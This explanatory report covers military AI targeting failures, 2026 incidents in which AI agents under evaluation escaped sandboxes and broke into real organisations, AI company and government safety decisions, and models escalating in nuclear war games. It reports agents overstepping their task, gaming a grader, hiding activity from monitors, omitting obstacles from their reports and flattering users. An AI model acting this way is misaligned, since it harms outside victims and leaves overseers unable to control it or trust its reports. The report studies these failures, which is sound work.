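Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut roughly 90% of the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. No one on these teams reviewed the school. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and the officials did not know whether one would have caught the error. A review would at least have involved mapping the civilians around the target, and the school operated openly.

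Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. He also described targeting as a career field that had withered over two decades, so part of the weakness predates the AI. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime and concluded that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

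Nobody caught the error at Minab in time. Commanders can call off a boarding until the last moment, and a boarding party can inspect the cargo, but a crew firing a missile from hundreds of kilometres away cannot look inside the target building.

### The order to speed up

In January 2026, weeks before the war, Hegseth announced an AI Acceleration Strategy to make the American military an "AI-first" force. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* quotes his promise to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" and a memo about giving three million civilian and military personnel access to leading AI models. The strategy covers work from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes, and it aims in part to use intelligence more quickly. According to TechRadar, more than 1.3 million people have used the department's GenAI.mil service, and they entered tens of millions of prompts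 within five months.

The case for speed is that the United States might have to fight China or another opponent that decides faster. AI can also save a lot of labour. Kahn and colleagues cite a study of the 18th Airborne Corps, in which 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the Iraq war.

The strategy's link to the two failures is plausible but unproven. The Pentagon had been expanding its use of Maven before January, so the strategy cannot be the main reason Central Command relied on it in February. The strategy may have played a larger role in the Chinese ship incident, since it encouraged ordinary staff to use AI models, but there is no evidence that the analyst was responding to it. Some intelligence officials told CNN that rapid adoption was pressuring analysts to produce and share information faster.

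Even rare errors become a serious problem when so many people use the tools. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 prompt in 100,000 leads to a serious false claim that the user misses. Ten million prompts would then produce 100 such claims, any of which could end up in a report that looks like all the others.

The Pentagon has retained its principles for responsible AI, which require that systems be traceable and that personnel exercise appropriate judgement, but these do not specify what an analyst should check. A more useful rule would require every AI-assisted report to carry a label and link each claim to its source, and would require someone to read the sources before forces act. These steps would add some of the delay that the strategy is meant to reduce.

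Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* calls it a myth that the main risks of military AI lie in the technology itself. This fits what is known about Minab, where the data were wrong and no one has found a malfunction. It fits the Chinese ship less well, because that failure required both the chatbot's false answer and the analyst's decision to pass it on. In 2024 the United States and China agreed to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons, but such a rule would not have prevented either failure, because people were making the decisions in both.

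## AI agents that attacked real systems during tests, 2026

At Minab and in the case of the Chinese ship, people took harmful actions after relying on bad information. An AI agent can take harmful actions itself, because it uses software tools over many steps with little human direction. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. By early August, Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had attacked outside organisations during tests. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called these the first publicly confirmed cases of leading AI models launching unauthorised attacks on real people and companies.

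The models and the people testing them both did something wrong in these cases. The dispute is over which fault matters more.

### How OpenAI set up the test

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. They were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and an internal research model trained to persist at long tasks and work with other agents. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag.

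The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, because they would have hidden what the models could do. This is a reasonable way to measure a hazard, but it left containment largely to the sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another.

Agents fetched the software packages they needed through a shared service. They also used it to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, so one weak point defeated two restrictions. Leveson and colleagues argued that redundancy does little against shared faults of this kind. OpenAI now says that its safeguards must be independent of one another.

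Many of the tasks were also probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

### The warnings before July

Agents had been escaping the sandbox since the spring. By 26 May, some had reached the internet through the shared service during training. Around then, an internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board.

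On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the shared service to communicate and to reach other systems, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. The alert was probably easy to discount because the intrusion, though real, looked like part of a hacking test. NORAD's staff had the opposite problem in 1979, when they at first took test data for a real attack.

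The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July. After discovering the next day that agents had taken administrator control of it, responders took the service offline, rebuilt it and closed the routes they knew about. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and on 8 July agents reached the internet again through a previously unknown weakness. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

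The restart looks like the worst of these decisions. By then OpenAI had proof that its agents would take over its systems if they could, and it had repaired only the weaknesses it had found. Stopping a test is nearly always safe and loses little except time and computing. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

OpenAI also has software that monitors a model's chain of thought, the working notes the model writes before it acts. Before July, the company used this software mainly on internal coding, not on research tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the attack. That may be true, but staff received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue, so the rule about pausing may matter more than an earlier warning.

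### What the agents were trying to do

The best outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

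OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model.

Agents given impossible tasks still tried to get a passing score. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated grader would check how they had obtained the flags. According to Wijk and colleagues, they broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how this grader worked. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the flags.

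OpenAI's simpler explanation is that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack, classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified about 60% as mainly interested in the grader and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues did not check these classifications in detail. On either account, the agents were trying to get a better score, not to damage Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own investigation, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

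In their notes, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One agent wrote that its task was impossible and its peers were attacking, and concluded, "We should continue." Another refused to take part, and a third avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's servers because of the ethical risk. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. Three to six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

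The agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded private code. Early on 12 July a large share of them, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process stopped them, but do not know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so none of its staff had decided to end it.

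The breach was serious but nowhere near a catastrophe, partly because the agents had such a narrow goal. However, OpenAI's containment had failed completely, leaving only Hugging Face's defences, an unexplained shutdown and the restraint of a few agents to limit the damage. One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

### When OpenAI found out

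Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and had reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

On 19 July a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems, which agents were again taking over. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that some matched those stolen in the attack. OpenAI disclosed the connection on 21 July.

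OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to learn that its own agents were behind it, and found out by investigating a different break-in. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. Wider training pauses and a shelved release came later.

### Three companies and one contractor

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Anthropic's Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. All six involved a test environment run by Irregular, a contractor. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

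The three models involved behaved differently. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. It eventually recognised in every run that the company was real, but never stopped for that reason.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. It had noted early on that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' date was 2026, which it thought had to be staged. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

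In a similar case, Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an unnamed organisation during a hacking test after Irregular failed to block internet access. The senator's office says that Meta disclosed this on 5 August, while Fortune (2026) says that the news outlet The Information first reported it on 6 August. OpenAI also had a problem in an Irregular test, separate from the attack on Hugging Face, which it blamed on a "testing environment misconfiguration", according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*.

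Irregular said there had been no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). That is consistent with Anthropic's account, in which the models used access that had been left open, but leaving it open was a failure by whoever was supposed to close it. A critic named Woodward told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident", and complained that Irregular had described the problem both as one incident and as the cause of many.

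After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that they did not establish an industry pattern. Meta's case adds less evidence of one than it seems to, because the cases share a cause, and a fault at one contractor can produce incidents at several companies whose models differ. It does show that several developers relied on the same contractor to keep their tests isolated and did not adequately check that it had.

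Some of these incidents went unnoticed for months. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, and the two affected organisations it could reach had not detected anything. An AI agent's access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, also took months to become known.

| Incident | Happened | Discovered | Notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
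| Claude models and three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | August | September |

In the Hugging Face case, discovery means the day OpenAI connected the attack to its agents, since the victim had noticed it earlier. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the first day of its review, but it had no real-time monitoring that would have prompted it to investigate in April.

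### The case for blaming the set-up

Anthropic calls its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software and instructions around a model. The hacking exercises instructed the models to attack something, and the models had been told, falsely, that they could not reach the real internet. Designers fill such exercises with realistic detail, so a convincing company website does not prove that the company exists. A person given the same false information might well have attacked the same targets, at least at first. Checking the network before the tests began would have prevented all three incidents.

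This explains the behavior of Mythos 5 and the research model fairly well. Like a president misled by a false warning, both acted on bad information that people had given them.

The argument can also be made for OpenAI. After the attack, the company measured how often its models would compromise systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the models had the instructions and software that customers use, which suggests that much of the danger came from the setting. The agents that turned to the message board were mostly those with impossible tasks, which they had no honest way to complete, and this supports the same conclusion.

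Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs were bad, or about 1 in 23,500. This low rate is weaker evidence because Anthropic does not say how many of the runs had a working internet connection. If only a few did, the models may have misused the internet quite often when they had it.

### The case for blaming the model

A configuration error cannot explain why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic says models in this position assumed the real company was part of the challenge, but its account describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs. The research model faced a similar error and stopped, but only after breaking in. The tests differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model's training can limit the harm when people make mistakes.

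Anthropic notes that its most recent model behaved best, and the company is cautiously hopeful that more advanced models will respond more appropriately. OpenAI's case is a reason to doubt this, because its research model was also new and capable, yet it drove the largest attack. OpenAI had deliberately trained the model to be persistent and cooperative, which made the attack more effective.

The set-up is also a weaker excuse for OpenAI's agents because they broke through the restrictions on internet access themselves, and many wrote that they were exceeding their task. ExploitGym had instructed them to use only the intended weakness. A well-behaved agent given an impossible task would have reported that it was impossible.

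OpenAI's review of its training records is the strongest evidence for this reading. During training, agents sometimes got around a missing tool or copied a hidden answer, and the automated scoring rewarded them for it. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on, and they shared data they weren't supposed to share much more often. By July the model had been behaving this way for some time.

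### Is a learned habit a technical failure?

The attack on Hugging Face counts as a technical failure because OpenAI did not intend its agents to behave that way. One objection is that training worked as designed, since it is supposed to strengthen whatever behavior earns a reward. On that view, the people who wrote the tasks and the scoring were responsible for the failure, much as the people who wrote the Mars Polar Lander's specification were responsible for its loss.

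The objection is right about where the behaviour came from, but it does not follow that the result is only human error. OpenAI says that the probing was especially common in training when tools or internet access were missing or broken, and that the scale of its training makes such faults hard to eliminate. Configuration errors thus helped teach the model to get around restrictions and later gave it occasions to do so. Once the model has learned to do this, it can do it in a test that somebody else has configured correctly, and fixing the old tasks will not remove the behaviour.

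Labeling an incident as human error or technical failure also affects who gets the blame. India first attributed its stray missile to a technical malfunction, which spared its officers. An AI company may find it more convenient to blame human error, since a configuration error in a test leaves the reputation of the model it sells intact. Anthropic's explanation has that advantage, although the company also published the evidence against that explanation and said it would approach the repairs as if it were responsible.

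The two main cases had different initial causes. At Anthropic, human error came first, and one model's conduct then made the harm worse. At OpenAI, the problem began with the model's learned behaviour, and people let it grow by continuing the test in June and restarting it in July. A better model would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Keeping the tests stopped would probably have prevented it too, without any advance in AI research.

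How much of the behaviour came from training is still uncertain. METR has called for investigations that trace such conduct to particular training runs, according to The Decoder, and says that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues could not do this at OpenAI because their agreement excluded the model's training and the staff's response to the warnings. OpenAI also set the dates they examined and could remove non-public information from their report, although they say that the report discloses any removal important to their conclusions. The evidence that training rewarded the behaviour therefore comes only from OpenAI. It is more credible because it reflects badly on the company, but nobody outside OpenAI has checked it.

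## Decisions at the top of AI companies and governments

The OpenAI staff who let a hacking test continue in June 2026 were deciding about a single experiment. Executives and boards decide whether to release a model and whether to keep training after something has gone wrong. Political leaders decide whether anyone can force the companies to be careful. Some of the best-documented decisions by these executives, boards and political leaders were to hurry, and others were to hold back.

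### A flattering model, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that engineers had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

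Before the launch, automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before release reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Although staff had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time, the testers did not name it as the problem and none of the pre-launch tests measured it. OpenAI followed the users' reactions and launched, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was obvious. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

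The flattery was a technical failure, and the decision to launch was a mild leadership failure, closer to bias than to recklessness. The decision-makers trusted numbers that did not measure what worried the testers. It is hard to tell how unreasonable this was without knowing how often testers have vague doubts about models that turn out fine. A stronger criticism is that OpenAI knew flattery was a risk but had no launch test for it, which makes this a known latent fault. The company has since promised to block launches based on testers' judgement, even when the numbers look good.

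### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set capability thresholds, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and required stronger safeguards for models that crossed them. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise.

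Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the main reason for a company not to stop development alone. The danger to the world depends on every developer, so if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

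In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) added that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models come out before such trials end. Governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Some safeguards may also be impossible for any single company to achieve, since RAND considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

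Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second let it lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The pledge also discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because this could have forced a pause. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to prefer an honest, weaker promise to one the company would not keep.

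They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi calls the change "basically giving up on hard commitments" and complains that Anthropic had already changed requirements when they were inconvenient. That complaint has some support. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied its stricter security standard, it narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, arguing that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk significantly.

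Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations: if it has a clear lead and cannot yet show that catastrophic risk is contained, or if every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not matched. A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the most dangerous situation. Anthropic would reply that pausing then would not make the world safer. That may be correct, but every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none will pause.

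### OpenAI stops and restarts

Six months later, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for good results. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that the largest planned runs were still on hold, while smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August.

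On 20 September a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems during the pause. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, cut training off from the internet and resumed training on 1 October.

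OpenAI did not announce the restart of frontier AI training until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses they had found during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

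In late September OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), GPT-6.2 omits obstacles from reports on its own work more often than the original GPT-6 Astra did, and shows more signs of recognising when someone is testing it. GPT-6.2 may still be better than the shelved model, but it has a version of a fault that contributed to OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1.

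These decisions are evidence against the claim that a leading company cannot stop on its own. OpenAI lost several weeks and remained one of the two leaders. But its pauses were short and partial, and they came only after incidents had occurred. OpenAI alone also decided when it was safe to restart. Its experience is weak evidence of whether a company could survive a year-long pause.

### Is it irrational to race?

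Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to be careful or to hurry. The invented numbers below measure how good each outcome is for them, with A's score first.

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A hurries | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B is careful, A gets 8 by hurrying and 6 by being careful. If B hurries, A gets 3 by hurrying and 1 by being careful. B faces the same choice, so both hurry and get 3, although each would have got 6 if both had been careful. Neither has made a reasoning error. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

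The trap depends on how dangerous a race is. If each developer got 0 when both hurried, A would do better to be careful when B hurried, because it would then get 1. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If they think a race makes extinction likely enough, joining one is irrational by their own standards.

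The trap is also weaker when developers face the same choice repeatedly. If each stays careful until the other hurries, and then hurries in every round after that, hurrying first gains 2 points once but loses 3 in every later round. Hurrying first is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of another round is below 40%. This strategy works only if each developer can see whether the other is being careful, and it fails if the next round is likely to be the last.

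Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the final round of a race to build the first powerful AI in *Racing to the precipice* (2013). Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them.

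Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the stronger one leads by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, which is also roughly what winning would then be worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The second team therefore holds back only if s is no more than d ÷ e, and this gives the leader's choice:

safety = d ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

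With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 50%, and at an enmity of 0.2 or below it is zero. Adding teams raises the risk because the top two are usually closer in capability. With a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Raising the maximum capability to 4, which makes skill matter more than cutting corners, lowers the average for two teams to 23%.

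Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because close rivals then take fewer precautions. In the repeated game, the danger falls when developers can see each other's precautions. These results suggest that companies should be more open about their safety measures than about how far ahead they are.

The model assumes that safety only slows a team down, that the first team takes everything, and that each team chooses once. Real companies share a market, and an unsafe product can lose them customers, as OpenAI risked with GPT-4o. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, but small leads, many competitors and strong enmity would probably make a real race more dangerous too.

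### Overconfidence and rivalry

A developer trapped by competition sees the danger and hurries anyway, while an overconfident one underestimates it. One way to tell them apart is to ask what each would do without competitors, since only the trapped developer would slow down.

Anthropic appears to have eased its AI safety restrictions under competitive pressure. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI's early restart of its cyber tests in July 2026 looks more like overconfidence, since there is no sign that a competitor forced it to resume that week.

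Overconfidence is more dangerous when several developers can act alone, because the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. If each of five companies independently had a 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would release it.

Personal rivalry counts as enmity in the race model, and there is some evidence of it from OpenAI's founding. In a May 2015 email disclosed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, Sam Altman told Musk that if somebody was going to build advanced AI, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In a 2017 email, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever recalled Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an AI dictatorship. A sincere judgement about who would use AI well is hard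 to distinguish from dislike, and both count as enmity in the model.

Rival AI companies have still cooperated in some ways. When Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside the company, Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Bloomberg reports that both companies have said it would make sense to pace development, even though they compete fiercely for business customers.

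### Who can overrule a chief executive?

An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's consent, but a company's chief executive answers to a board that can dismiss him. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, with four of its six members voting to remove him. It said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company, and its duty was to humanity rather than to investors.

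Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, including Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

The evidence is mixed on whether this was a fight between safety and speed, as people often describe it. Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A law firm hired by OpenAI after his return concluded that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development.

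In either case, the board had the legal power to remove Altman but could not keep him out. It had given little public explanation, and many employees stood to make money from a planned share sale that his removal put at risk. A board that wants to stop a launch against the chief executive's wishes would need evidence that can persuade the staff.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the safety policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and chooses some of its directors. Staff can report breaches anonymously. These arrangements make it harder to break the policy quietly, but they do not stop the company's leaders from agreeing to weaken it. According to Semafor, a board member defended the February rewrite of the policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to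 the mast".

### The White House accord

Governments could change the payoffs in the race by penalizing developers that hurry. In the table above, a penalty of more than 2 points would make caution the better choice whatever the other developer did. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, contains no such penalty. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce these promises in court. The Associated Press reported that Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI.

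Vice President JD Vance made much of the case for this position in Paris in February 2025, arguing that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. He also suggested that when large companies ask for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would mainly protect those companies from competition. Supporters add that American rules would not bind China, so a slowdown might only give China the lead. Governments can also use existing law after an incident. In November, California sued OpenAI over 80 incidents that the state says showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

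Vance's concern about large companies is a good reason to write rules carefully, but a weaker objection to rules that apply only to the largest developers. The argument about China has the same structure as Anthropic's argument for dropping its pledge. A president who thinks a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as a disaster is giving e a high value, and racing may follow logically from that, though he could still be badly wrong about the chance of disaster. His refusal to regulate also affects the companies, since Anthropic gave an "anti-regulatory political climate" as one reason for the rewrite.

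### Auditors and embedded evaluators

An outside auditor examines what a company hands over, usually against a stated standard. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can look for problems that nobody there has reported.

Anthropic's policy provides for two outside reviews. The first checks roughly once a year whether the company followed its own procedures, not whether the results were safe. In the second, experts with no financial interest in Anthropic read a nearly complete version of its report on the risks of its models and publish their criticisms. This review is compulsory only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic's own officials decide whether these conditions are met.

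OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on 16 November 2026 and linked them to the White House accord. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

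Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages, and that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called the promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

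Apollo can publish unfavourable findings and explain how OpenAI's redactions affect them. But according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, a job suited to an auditor. The two approaches therefore work best together, with evaluators looking for unknown problems and auditors checking whether the company kept its promises.

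Neither Anthropic's reviewers nor OpenAI's evaluators have the power to stop a release. Better information alone may not be enough, as the ignored alert of June 2026 showed. An evaluator who could take a warning directly to the board, and publish it if the board did nothing, would be harder to ignore.

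## Language models and people in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary nuclear states. If human judgement is a danger in a crisis, a machine might judge better. Few people want a chatbot to decide on a nuclear strike, but armed forces already use language models for intelligence and planning, so a model's tendencies could affect the advice a leader receives.

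In 2024 Rivera and colleagues tested five models in a simulated 14-day crisis among eight countries, each run by a model. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the simulation began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no triggering event, and that the models chose among 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a conflict. All five were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes nuclear, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. The researchers found no pattern that predicted when a model would escalate.

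In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues presented a simulated crisis between the United States and China to both language models and national security experts. Payne (2026) reports in *AI Arms and Influence* that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed, and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents.

### Twenty-one games

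Kenneth Payne of King's College London wanted longer games in which players could learn and build reputations. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had better technology, while the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader who tolerated risk. The seven scenarios included a contest over resources, the fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival.

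On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides chose at the same time. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000, but the models received only descriptions in words. Occasionally, to simulate an accident, the program replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one and notified only that model.

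At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was the game GPT-5.2 played against itself. At least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 76% of the games. Each model's percentages below seem to be out of 14, counting both sides of its game against itself, so 7% would be a single case. The win–loss records exclude the games that models played against themselves.

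| Model | Used tactical weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war | Record without a deadline | Record with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1–3 | 3–5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0–4 | 6–2 |

Eight of the 30 available actions involved a concession, and no model ever chose one. Nuclear threats and attacks rarely made an opponent back down. The other side de-escalated 25% of the time after a nuclear-level action, and only 18% of the time after tactical nuclear use or worse.

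Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than any other model's. In games with no stated end, it was restrained, using tactical weapons in about one case in six, and it lost all four games against other models. In the 12 games with a time limit, it used them every time it played and won six games out of eight. The median of its highest scores rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) to 900 (beyond a strategic nuclear threat).

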